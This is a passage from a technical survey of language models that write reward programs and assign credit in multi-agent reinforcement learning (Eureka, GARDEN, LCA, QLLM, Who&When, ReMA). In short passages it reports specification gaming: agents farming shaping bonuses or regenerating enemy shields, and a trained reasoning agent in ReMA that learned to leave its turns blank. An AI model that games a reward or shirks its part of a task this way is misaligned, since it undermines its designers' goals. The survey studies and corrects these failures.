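The evolved rewards for Capture the Flag began with 13 events that people had chosen. A language model can propose the events too. It has learned from a vast amount of text that soup needs a dish, so from a description of the kitchen it can write code that pays a cook for fetching one while the soup is cooking. Some of its guesses will be bad, so researchers usually put the model in a loop:

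1. The model receives the environment's source code, or a summary of its variables, and a description of the task in plain language.
2. It writes several *reward programs*, which are pieces of code that compute shaping rewards from the state and the actions.
3. A checker rejects programs that crash or return the wrong kind of output. The model may get the error message and a chance to repair the code.
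4. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a new team on each remaining program.
5. The loop scores each team on the original task, without the shaping rewards.
6. The model receives the scores and some training statistics, and writes the next batch.

The model works only between training runs. Once the agents have learned, they act without it.

Eureka made this loop well known with single agents. According to Su and colleagues, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Text2Reward added comments from people and reached success rates above 94% on new locomotion tasks. CARD saved time by checking reward code against recorded behaviour, so not every revision needed a new training run.

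Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gave a language model tools for searching the full history of its attempts. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, the best rewards led to an average success rate of 92%, compared with 79% for Eureka's method with the same language model and 1% for training on success alone.

The programs look much like rewards that people write, and their constants are just as hard to justify. In *LERO*, Wei, Shan and Li (2025) used the loop on a task where each agent guides a partner to a landmark. One of the programs gives an agent minus twice the partner's distance from the landmark, plus 15 points if that distance is below 0.1, 8 if it is below 0.2 or 4 if it is below 0.3. The agent gets another 3 points for staying within 0.3 of its partner. If the partner is 0.15 from the landmark and the agent is close by, the reward for one step is −0.3 + 8 +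 3 = 10.7 points.

### Selecting by the task score

LERO's bonuses are not potential-based, so agents could learn to collect them instead of doing the task. To guard against this, most versions of the loop keep the program whose team scores highest on the original task, without counting the shaping rewards.

Suppose one program gives a point whenever a cook picks up a dish, and the cooks learn to pick up and put down the same dish 150 times. Cooks trained with a second program earn only 60 shaping points but deliver five soups. The loop keeps the second program because its team scores 100 on the task and the first team scores 0, even though the first team earned more shaping points.

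This protection depends on how well the task score measures what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a StarCraft benchmark whose designers rewarded agents for damaging enemies' health and shields. Shields grow back, and the agents learned to exploit this. A loop that selected by damage would have favoured the exploit, while one that selected by wins would have kept it only if it also won battles. Li and colleagues also mention that a policy can score well while producing unnatural movement, which a history of scores and training curves would not reveal.

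### Pairs of cooks in four kitchens

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used the loop to train pairs of cooks in four Overcooked kitchens. The language model wrote four reward programs in each of two generations. MAPPO trained a new pair on each program for a short, fixed period, and only the points for delivered soups determined which program won. The table shows the average points per episode.

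| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best of first generation | Best of second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The proportional gains were largest in Forced Coordination, where the cooks must pass items across a counter, and Coordination Ring, where they share a circular corridor. In these two kitchens, cooks most easily get in each other's way or have to wait.

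Besides the scores, the model received three statistics about each team. One of them, *payoff imbalance*, measures how unevenly the program divides its shaping rewards. If two cooks collect totals of S₁ and S₂, it is

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|),

so totals of 30 and 10 give 0.5. In Forced Coordination, the imbalance fell between generations, which fits with programs that had started to pay both sides of a handoff. The other statistics measure whether the cooks' shaping rewards rise and fall together, and how strongly their actions depend on each other. Urgun and Gungor did not repeat the search without these statistics, so it is unclear how much they helped.

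The comparison leaves out hand-designed shaping rewards. The baseline teams' only reward was 20 points per soup, even though Carroll and colleagues had published bonuses for onions, dishes and soups in 2019. The results show that a model can write useful bonuses, but a person's bonuses might have worked just as well.

The written rewards also had an advantage because each was the best of several attempts. The reported spread is across episodes, not repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much luck contributed. Luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 to 153, but it could explain one from 180 to 188.

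Two published figures for the Coordination Ring baseline seem inconsistent. The baseline is listed with an average of 0.15 deliveries and 13 points, but at 20 points per delivery, 0.15 deliveries would be worth 3 points. The correct average is probably 0.65 deliveries, which also fits the researchers' description of 7.65 deliveries as nearly a 12-fold increase.

In Cramped Room, the best teams averaged 9.4 soups in 200 steps from a single pot. Under the original rules, adding three onions, cooking them for 20 steps and taking out the soup would occupy the pot for at least 24 steps, so a team could make at most eight soups. The recipe, cooking time or episode length must have been different, so the scores are not comparable with those from the original game.

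### One reward program for several scenarios

A more demanding test is to use a written reward in a setting the model did not design it for. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a model write one reward program for a whole family of scenarios, then trained new teams on it in scenarios hidden from the model during the search. The study also included hand-made shaping as a baseline.

One family consisted of Overcooked kitchens and the other of battles in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark. In each family, the model worked with three scenarios and Urgun held back two.

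The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, could read the source code, including the built-in shaping, examine recorded games and trained networks, and write programs to analyse them. It wrote six reward programs per family, in three generations of two, and could test drafts of each in up to two training runs. Each finished program was then used to train a team in each of the three development scenarios. The program with the highest average improvement over the built-in shaping was selected under a fixed rule.

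Each family therefore needed 18 assessment runs and up to 12 trial runs, each lasting about five million steps. (A trial run could sometimes double as an assessment.)

Two examples show what the model did with this access:

- **An unused pot.** In a kitchen with two pots, the model analysed eight recorded episodes and found that the second pot had stayed empty throughout. It wrote a reward that took demand for soup into account and shared some of the credit for production. The cooks then used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve.
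- **Overcautious penalties.** In a battle of five marines against six, a first draft won only 22 of 256 games. The model looked at missed chances to fire, removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. The new draft won 238 games.

The second example fits the concern that individual rewards can give teammates interests that conflict with the team's, though the model changed several terms at once. Both examples come from drafts, not from the programs Urgun finally tested.

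Compared with the built-in shaping, the selected program raised the points for delivered soups in the hidden kitchens by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and 52.5% in Counter Circuit. The next table gives percentage win rates in the hidden battles, averaged over ten training runs.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units a side | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 27.3 | 74.6 | 51.0 |
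| Written with Eureka-style feedback | 87.6 | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Written with fixed diagnostics | 91.2 | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| GARDEN | 96.1 | 83.6 | 89.9 |

The two middle rows come from searches with the same number of programs and trial runs, but the model received only standard reports. In the search with fixed diagnostics, the reports covered the built-in baseline and all earlier generations. In the search with Eureka-style feedback, the model refined only the best program from the previous generation.

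Most of the average gain comes from the first battle, where all three written rewards did far better than the built-in one. The built-in shaping rewards damage to enemies, which may be a poor guide for an outnumbered team that needs to keep its own units alive. In the second battle, GARDEN gained 9 percentage points, and the program written with Eureka-style feedback did worse than the built-in shaping.

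The kitchen baseline had a handicap. The built-in shaping gives a cook 3 points for each ingredient added to a pot, 3 for fetching a dish that the team needs, and 5 for taking out the finished soup. A three-ingredient soup therefore earns 17 points in bonuses, almost as much as the 20 for delivering it. The software's reference setup reduces these bonuses during training, but Urgun kept both the built-in and the written shaping at a constant weight. Reducing the built-in bonuses might have narrowed the gap, and a person could have done that by changing one setting.

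The comparison between the three written rewards is also less certain than the ten training runs suggest, because Urgun ran each search only once. The repeated runs show how reliably a team learns from a particular program, but another search might have produced a better or worse program. GARDEN's search also used 155 model calls and 15 million input tokens, while the other two used 18 calls and about 3.5 million tokens each. Its lead could come from better evidence, more computation, or a lucky search.

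The hidden scenarios were not entirely new either. Urgun had looked at one of the battles in pilot experiments. Both kitchens are well-known layouts, so they may have been in the model's training data.

Even so, GARDEN gives much better evidence than the earlier kitchen study that rewards written by language models can beat an environment's built-in shaping. A person given the same 30 training runs might also have beaten that shaping, but Urgun did not test this.

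### How much the reward contributes

LERO's results show why the reward should be tested separately. Its language model wrote both reward programs and functions that gave the agents extra information. The researchers tested the method on two navigation tasks, Spread with three agents and Reference with two, and measured the percentage of landmarks covered.

| Task and learner | Original | Written rewards | Written observations | Both |
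|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, MAPPO | 24.0 | 32.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Spread, VDN | 38.0 | 36.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Spread, QMIX | 24.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Reference, MAPPO | 23.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Reference, VDN | 23.0 | 38.0 | not listed | 83.0 |
| Reference, QMIX | 29.0 | 31.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 |

The largest improvement, from 23% to 83%, is in the one row with no result for observations alone. In four of the other five rows, adding the written rewards to the written observations made no difference. On average, the rewards alone added about 6 percentage points, while rewards and observations together added about 30.

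The extra observations include distances to landmarks and which landmark an agent should reach. The function that computes them receives every agent's observations, so it can also pass information between agents. This can help when an agent cannot observe everything it needs, a problem that no reward would remove.

The rewards also worked better with some learning algorithms than others. In Spread, they helped MAPPO and QMIX but slightly hurt VDN. The researchers suggest that the individual rewards written by the language model may conflict with VDN's way of dividing credit among agents.

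### Revising the reward during training

Su and colleagues expect language models to be especially useful for adjusting rewards as agents learn. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) tested a cautious version of this idea on five foraging tasks, where agents search a grid for food and sometimes have to collect it together.

Their models do not write free-form code. People defined six components of a potential function, such as progress towards food and how evenly the agents spread over the targets. One model diagnoses what is going wrong, and another proposes a weight for each component and an overall strength for the shaping. (The potential can depend on a memory of earlier events, so the researchers don't assume that the usual guarantee holds.)

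At two points during training, the program makes copies of the current team. One copy continues with the old reward, and six others train with proposed changes to it. The program adopts a new reward only if the team trained with it does better on the original task during this short test. In one run, the program accepted a change at the first point and kept the existing reward at the second.

This helped QMIX most on an 8 × 8 grid with two agents and one piece of food, where teams with revised shaping averaged 0.83 and the next-best teams averaged 0.53. It helped MAPPO most on the hardest task, which had three agents and four pieces of food. The table shows the MAPPO scores for that task, where 1 is perfect.

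| Reward | Average over training | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Fixed shaping chosen by people | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Fixed shaping chosen by a model | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Shaping revised during training | 0.72 | 0.98 |

When the shaping stayed fixed, the model's choice did barely better than the one people made. The full method did clearly better, but it was also more likely to benefit from luck, because it kept the best of several copies of the team at each point. A control with random proposals would help separate the effect of the model's proposals from the effect of this selection. Another result suggests that the quality of the proposals matters. On a 10 × 10 grid, with QMIX as the learner, a single model that proposed changes without a separate critic averaged 0.26, while the pair of models averaged 0.32, although both went through the same tests.

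This testing requires a lot of computation. In the shorter experiments, the preliminary run, the initial search and the test copies used about 11.4 million steps, while the final training run used about 2 million. On the hardest task, QMIX never scored above 0.10 with any of the rewards, but it trained for only a fifth as long as MAPPO, so the two learners are not directly comparable.

### What the loop still needs from people

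The loop selects reward functions by a number, and somebody has to decide what that number measures. For example, in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 trucks that save fuel by driving close together in convoys. The trucks can wait for one another at hubs, change speed, or both. In three of the six tasks, the goal given to the language model was to form as many convoys as possible while reducing delays.

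That sentence doesn't specify how much delay a convoy is worth. The score used for selection does:

J = (share of distance driven in convoys) − (delay as a share of normal travel time).

An increase of one percentage point in convoy driving therefore offsets an increase of one percentage point in delay. A company with urgent deliveries would want a different formula, although it could use the same sentence. Language has replaced the hand-written shaping, but a person still sets the trade-off between the goals as a number.

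On these three tasks, the best scores with model-written rewards were 15% to 21% higher than with human-designed ones. On the three tasks where only fuel mattered, the model-written rewards did better on two and about 3% worse on the third. The model may therefore help most when a reward has to balance several goals, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

The truck researchers also found that the highest score can mislead when many agents learn together, because training may reach a good result briefly and then get worse. Before comparing scores, their program discards rewards whose training curves don't improve and settle down. This filter deals with one effect of non-stationarity by choosing more carefully among finished training runs.

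Those runs usually take the most time and computation. Su and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4 call at 1 to 10 cents, and evaluating the finished reward code takes almost no time. Li and colleagues needed an average of 9 to 134 minutes to train and test each candidate, depending on the task, and tried 72 or 128 candidates per search. For a grid of 16 traffic lights, 128 candidates at 61 minutes each would take about 130 hours run one after another. *EvoNav* (2026) reduces the training needed for robot navigation by screening rewards with simple rules and small trial policies before full training.

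The search also needs a capable language model. When Li and colleagues replaced theirs with one that did not reason before answering, the search produced almost no improvement.

Finally, the loop needs a learner that can use the reward. In the kitchens and battles, MAPPO's central critic helped to separate one agent's effect from another's. Li and colleagues' traffic experiments come closer to leaving coordination to the reward, because each traffic light learned independently from its own part of the reward. All the search methods ended with nearly the same delays. The researchers attribute this to information about delays arriving at every step, which leaves less for a clever search to add.

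As with the evolved rewards, the loop cannot select among reward functions until some team succeeds. The language model's general knowledge helps in the kitchen task, where it can reward sensible steps before any soup is delivered, but not in the all-or-nothing game.

### The proposed experiments, almost a year later

Researchers have run parts of three of the five experiments that Su and colleagues proposed in January 2026. None of the studies described here covers the other two.

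| Experiment | Closest test so far | What that test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward quality | In part: GARDEN against built-in shaping, with ten training runs each, and 100 trucks with human-designed rewards | The proposed robot-control and resource-sharing tasks, and a count of the hours that people spend on design |
| Transfer | In part: GARDEN reused one program in new kitchens and larger battles | Whether one description works across warehouses, patrols, sensor networks and traffic |
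| Adaptation | In part: LLM-ALSO revised rewards as agents learned | Recovery after new agents join, the goal changes or the physics changes |
| Scale | Not run: the truck study had 100 agents, but only one team size | How learning and design effort change as a team grows from 2 agents to 50 |
| Legibility | Not run | Whether people understand a description better than reward code |

GARDEN's transfer result casts doubt on the claim that numerical rewards cannot scale. The model developed its battle program with teams of five and eight, and the same code, a fixed numerical reward, then worked unchanged for teams of ten. A good reward written by a person might also carry over to larger teams, in which case the model's advantage would be finding such a reward with less human work. The proposed scaling experiment would measure that work, but it should also include people who can use the same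 number of training runs as the model.

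## Language models as judges of each agent's contribution

A reward program gives rewards for events that a person or a language model chose in advance. A language model can also look at what the agents did and judge who helped. Given a description of the kitchen and a record of a shift, it could credit the cook who filled the pot and not the cook who stood in the doorway. This would give each agent its own signal, which a shared reward does not do.

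Researchers have used language models as judges in three main ways:

- The model ranks situations from one agent's point of view, and a program fits a reward to the rankings.
- The model acts as a central critic, which reads the whole team's record and gives each agent a number for each step.
- The model writes a formula for sharing credit, as code, and training then uses the formula without consulting the model again.

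### Ranking situations for one agent at a time

Suppose a model has to say which of two moments is better for a team. If one agent has moved towards the goal and the other away from it, there may be no clear answer. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, avoid this problem by asking about each agent separately. Their method, LLM-guided credit assignment (LCA), works as follows:

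1. A program samples pairs of consecutive situations and describes them in words, labelling one agent "ego" and the others "teammate".
2. The language model receives the team's goal and judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. If it did, the later situation ranks higher for that agent. If not, the earlier one does.
3. A neural network σᵢ learns to give each situation a score for agent i that fits these rankings. It uses the same formula as ARMS, which is called the Bradley–Terry model.
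4. During training, agent i receives the change in its score, rᵢ = σᵢ(s′) − σᵢ(s), or zero if it stays still.

The program can query the model about the same pair several times. If the model picks the later situation in a fraction p of its answers, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 2.20 if p is 0.9, 1.10 if p is 0.75, and zero if the answers are evenly split. An agent therefore gets little or no reward for a move when the model's answers are split almost evenly. But if the model wrongly picks the earlier situation nine times out of ten, the agent gets −2.20 for a good move.

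The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and makes an exception when an agent stands still. Suppose an agent's score rises by 1 when it moves, then falls by 1 because of a teammate while the agent stands still. The agent keeps the point, so the bonuses no longer cancel out and the usual guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

Lin and colleagues tested LCA on three tasks, with three training runs for each method. The agents learned with independent PPO.

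| Task | Agents | Goal | Results with different judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Switch | 2 | Trigger two switches to open a door, then reach a target | GPT-4o led to the best possible return, and a small Llama model failed |
| Victim-Rubble | 2 | One agent clears rubble while the other heals victims, one of whom is behind rubble | All the judges led to the best return |
| Pistonball | 5 | Pistons push a ball to the left | Two Llama models led to the best policy, and GPT-4o was slower |

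LCA learned faster than MAPPO, QMIX and VDN trained on the team reward. In the first two tasks, it also beat MAPPO trained on a hand-designed individual reward, which gave an agent 1 point for triggering a switch, reaching the target, clearing rubble or healing a victim. Those events are rare, whereas LCA rewards nearly every move. A hand-designed bonus for approaching the right switch would have been a fairer comparison. Pistonball had no individual-reward baseline because the researchers knew of no simple one.

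A comparison with a human-written ranking rule is more informative because it used the same scoring and training method. The rule did about as well as GPT-4o in Two-Switch and better in Pistonball, where GPT-4o had trouble with the physics. In Victim-Rubble it was slightly slower, because it always sent the clearing agent to the rubble that blocked a passage, even if a harmless piece was on the way. Much of LCA's advantage therefore seems to come from frequent individual rewards, which a human-written rule can also provide. People also supplied some of the language model's knowledge, since the Victim-Rubble prompt specified which pieces of rubble blocked the only passage and that the healer should wait for a clear path.

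### Assuming that teammates do their part

In Two-Switch, each agent should go to the switch that its teammate leaves free. If both keep changing targets in response to each other, they trigger neither switch. One agent may also learn to trigger both switches while the other does nothing. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues' prompt tells the model to assume that the teammate "will take the best action for the team at this step".

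Under this assumption, an agent's credit doesn't depend on how competent its partner currently is. Pareto Actor-Critic makes a similar assumption, which helped its agents in the climbing game. But the assumption doesn't account for how the partner changes during training, and LCA's results don't show that a language model can track what the partner is likely to do next.

The assumption can also mislead the agents. Suppose both stand halfway between the two switches. Going left is a good choice for either agent if the other goes right, so the judge could approve when both go left. Once one agent has started moving, the judge may be able to tell which switch each should take, since the prompt describes the teammate's position. A teammate that never learns to use a switch is a harder case. The other agent should then trigger both, but a judge that expects the teammate to do its part may discourage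 this.

### A critic that hands out numbers

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model a larger role. In its method, LLM-MCA, the model reads a batch of all the agents' observations and actions and the team's rewards. It then assigns a credit to each agent at each step, with an explanation. The agents train on these credits instead of the team's reward.

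The prompt describes the task and two common mistakes, which are sending too few agents to a job and sending too many. An extension, LLM-TACA, also gives each agent a suggested task as an extra input. These suggestions fade out during training because the trained agents have to work without them.

The language model was Gemma-7B, a small open model. The table shows average scores over five training runs.

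| Task | LLM-MCA | LLM-TACA | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 195 | 210 | 175 | 175 |
| Spaceworld, where two satellites move mirror parts without colliding | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Foraging, average of seven versions | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Robotic warehouse, average of three versions | 13.3 | 24.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The gains in the warehouse are very large, but the comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the reward. LLM-MCA's agents used double DQN, a form of Q-learning, and the study has no baseline that trains double DQN on the plain team reward.

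In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, independent Q-learning with the team reward averaged 195 over 25 rounds of the climbing game, the same as LLM-MCA. If both studies used the same payoffs, LLM-MCA's score is no evidence that its credits helped. A pair that always played A would have scored 275. LLM-MCA's critic could read every joint action and its reward, so it could have identified the best choice from a single round in which both agents played A.

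Nagpal and colleagues present the written explanations as an advantage because a user can see why an agent received its credit. But a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong credit, and the researchers judged the critic by how well its agents performed. They did not compare its credits with each agent's actual effect.

### Credit formulas as code

Consulting a language model throughout training is slow. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, had a model write the credit formula once, before training. QLLM keeps the team's reward and replaces QMIX's mixing network with fixed code that calculates

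Q_tot(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(s) Qᵢ + b(s).

Each agent still learns its own value Qᵢ. The code sets the weight wᵢ that each value gets in state s, and an adjustment b. In the standard setup, one model drafts three versions of the code, a program runs each to catch errors, and a second model reads them and chooses the best. This process repeats for three rounds and, unlike the search for a reward program, doesn't require training a team on each draft.

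QLLM did better than QMIX and other baselines in foraging, football, navigation and two difficult StarCraft battles. It also led in a navigation task with 25 agents. In the StarCraft experiments, two million training steps took 5.4 hours with QLLM and about 9 hours with QMIX. A single draft without the second model did only slightly better than QMIX in StarCraft.

People also contributed to these formulas through the prompts they wrote. In the StarCraft prompt, they recommended giving more weight to units that attack from outside the enemy's reach, and they specified the distances.

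The formula is ordinary code, so anyone can check it, and the football program that Li and colleagues print seems to contain two mistakes. They say it gives high credit to a player who carries the ball near the goal. According to their prompt, three entries of the state record whether nobody, the agents' team or the opponents have the ball, in that order, but the program reads the first entry as possession by the agents' team. It also looks up the ball carrier in entries that the prompt marks as invalid.

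If the printed prompt and program are accurate, the program applies its defensive rule whenever the agents' team has the ball. A player with the ball then gets 35.5% of the weight, and three teammates half the length of the pitch away (a distance of 1) get 21.5% each. The agents still did better than the baselines, so good performance doesn't prove that the credit was sensible. Running the code would not have revealed these mistakes, and the second model evidently missed them.

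The formula also limits QLLM, however good the code is, because in any one state the weights are fixed and the agents' contributions add up, as in VDN. QLLM therefore can't represent the climbing game, or even the payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 8 that QMIX learned correctly.

Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward*, used code differently. In their method, LaRe, GPT-4o writes a function φ that turns each state and action into about five measurements, such as a distance from a target. A neural network f then learns how much reward the measurements are worth. For a single agent, training minimises

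[R − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ))]²,

where R is the total reward for the episode. If an episode earned −60 and the network's rewards add up to −50, training adjusts the network to reduce the gap. For teams, LaRe gives each agent its own rewards. The language model thus decides what to measure, but the results of the episodes determine what the measurements are worth.

Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on navigation and predator–prey tasks with 6, 15 and 30 agents, which received a reward only at the end of each episode. LaRe beat earlier methods for dividing up such rewards, and in some tasks it matched or outperformed training on the true reward at every step. Performance fell sharply when all the agents received the average of their learned rewards, so crediting agents individually mattered.

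The measurements were more useful in some tasks than others. With six agents, their average correlation with the true reward was 0.50 in navigation and 0.12 in the predator–prey task, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for the original state variables. The tasks also suited the method because their rewards build up step by step, whereas an all-or-nothing reward is much harder to express as a sum.

### Comparing what agents see

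In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare agents in pairs. The model receives images from both agents' cameras and decides which agent is contributing more to the team, or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, because the order of the images can bias a model's choice. Four agents therefore require 12 comparisons at a time. The number grows quadratically rather than exponentially with the number of agents, but 50 agents would still require 2,450.

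The Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores, and a further calculation turns these into shares that add up to 1. Each agent's share is its potential for reward shaping. With two agents, the share is the fraction of comparisons that the agent wins. If one agent's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and γ is 0.99, that agent receives 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.24 points, while its partner receives −0.25.

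Thus, when one teammate gains, the other loses almost exactly as much. A permanent reward like this could make them compete, but potential-based shaping doesn't change the task's equilibria.

Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks in which the team received a reward only for finishing or failing. Two robots had to pass through a doorway without colliding, three had to herd sheep, and four had to collect balls. The robots succeeded 52%, 68% and 46% of the time, compared with 2%, 6% and 3% with MAPPO alone. Asking the language model to score each agent directly worked less well and made training less stable, although it did about as well in Overcooked.

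The researchers also checked how often the models' comparisons agreed with a detailed reward hand-written for the simulator. GPT-5.1 agreed 72% of the time, Gemini 70%, and three small Qwen models between 43% and 52%. Most errors occurred when both robots were facing a wall. More accurate models led to better teams, and repeating the question helped the weaker models most.

Wang and colleagues used the hand-written reward only for analysis, because it relies on information that real robots would not have. The results therefore don't show whether that reward would have trained better teams than the model's comparisons did. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparisons do not remove non-stationarity.

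### Can language models tell who was responsible?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models' judgement directly in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using logs from teams of language-model agents that failed at a task. They built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 such failures. The tasks involved finding answers to real-world questions, often on the web. Some logs come from automatically assembled teams, and the rest, which are much longer, come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One.

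In each log, experts identified the agent and step responsible for the failure. They counted a mistake as *decisive* if correcting it, and having everything afterwards go correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes were decisive, they chose the earliest. Like a difference reward, this test is counterfactual, but it assumes an ideal continuation, much as LCA assumes an ideal teammate.

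GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It did best at naming the right step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The task is hard for people too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own.

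By October 2026, newer models did considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
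| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs and 63 short ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at finding the step in long logs would be a single log. The high scores for naming the agent in long logs should also be read with caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other. A model could therefore do fairly well by usually blaming that agent.

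Zheng and colleagues also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find the responsible step. When Qwen 2.5 7B read the long logs one step at a time, it found the responsible step in none of them, but a probe on its activations found it in 28.6%. The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain information that is missing from their answers. However, a probe learns from labelled logs, which the prompted model doesn't see, so part of the difference may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where in a log the decisive errors usually occur.

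### From blame to reward

These scores indicate only indirectly how well a model would assign credit in a kitchen or a StarCraft battle. In Who&When, exactly one agent acts at a time, whereas cooks and soldiers act simultaneously. The logs contain only failures, and the judge has to find one agent to blame. A model that assigns rewards also has to recognise useful actions, including those in episodes that fail for other reasons.

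In some ways, though, the logs are harder to judge. The long ones in Zheng and colleagues' study average 29 steps, and the judge has to decide which early mistake ruined the result. In LCA, the model judges only whether one action helped. A model that can't find the decisive error in a long log may still recognise an unhelpful action, such as a cook walking away from an empty pot.

A reward can also be useful despite many random errors. Suppose a judge gives an agent 1 point for a helpful action and −1 for an unhelpful one, but gets it wrong 30% of the time. The averages are then 0.4 and −0.4, and the agent needs about 21 trials to tell the actions apart. By the same standard, an agent in the team of 101 that each choose 0 or 1 needs 400 trials when it sees only the team's reward. A judge that is right just 55% of the time would be about as informative as that shared reward.

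Lin and colleagues tested this kind of error by randomly reversing some of the rankings from their human-written rule. At 70% accuracy in Two-Switch, training failed with one ranking per pair but produced some useful policies with four. If the errors are independent, most of the four rankings are wrong only 8% of the time, and they tie 26% of the time, in which case the agent gets almost no reward.

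Systematic errors are more harmful than random ones. A judge with 70% accuracy might be right 70% of the time in every situation, or always right in some situations and always wrong in others. In the second case, further trials reinforce the wrong action in the situations the judge gets wrong, and asking the judge again doesn't help. GPT-4o's trouble with the physics of Pistonball may be an error of this kind.

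The harm from a wrong judgement also depends on how training uses it. LLM-MCA's credits replace the team's reward, so its agents can end up maximizing mistaken credits. QLLM's learner still has to predict the team's reward, although a bad formula can make accurate predictions impossible. LaRe can learn to ignore a useless measurement but can't add one that the language model left out. In MARS-RA, a wrong comparison can't create a new equilibrium, but it can steer the agents to a poor one, as Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potential did.

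## Do the difficulties return in teams of language-model agents?

Su and colleagues also propose teams of language models that coordinate through conversation. Such teams can run on prompts alone, but if developers also train them by reinforcement learning, the agents again need a numerical reward.

That number is usually a score for the team's final answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the team attempts the same question several times. Attempt i then receives

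Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt receives 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything the agents wrote in the correct attempts more likely, including the contributions of an agent that did nothing useful. If all eight attempts fail, they all equal the average and nobody learns anything.

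Long tasks make this feedback very coarse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-repair setup in which an agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (pieces of words) per task. Plain GRPO would give all those tokens the same credit. By July 2026, Zhang had found 56 methods for dividing up credit, but only four were for multiple agents.

### An agent that stops contributing

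The lazy agents that Sunehag and colleagues described in 2017 also appear in teams of language-model agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues studied a system called ReMA in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025). In ReMA, a "meta-thinking" agent that plans and monitors takes turns on mathematics problems with a "reasoning" agent that does the calculations. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what its partner had written.

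The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents influenced the conversation substantially. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised it only to 75.6%.

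Part of the cause was the training objective, which divided each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. Suppose the agents could solve a problem correctly in either two turns or four. All else being equal, each turn of the shorter conversation gets half of the signal and each turn of the longer one gets a quarter, so training reinforces the shorter conversation more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter.

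Zhang and colleagues also state that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but under their formula each turn's penalty is larger, because the negative score is divided by fewer turns. The bias therefore explains laziness only when short conversations succeed often enough.

The researchers removed the division by turns, added a small bonus for turns that influenced the next one, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earned a reward if hiding that earlier work made a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven mathematics benchmarks, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

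| Agents | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, trained on the shared score | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Two agents, trained with all three changes | 58.43 | 62.49 |

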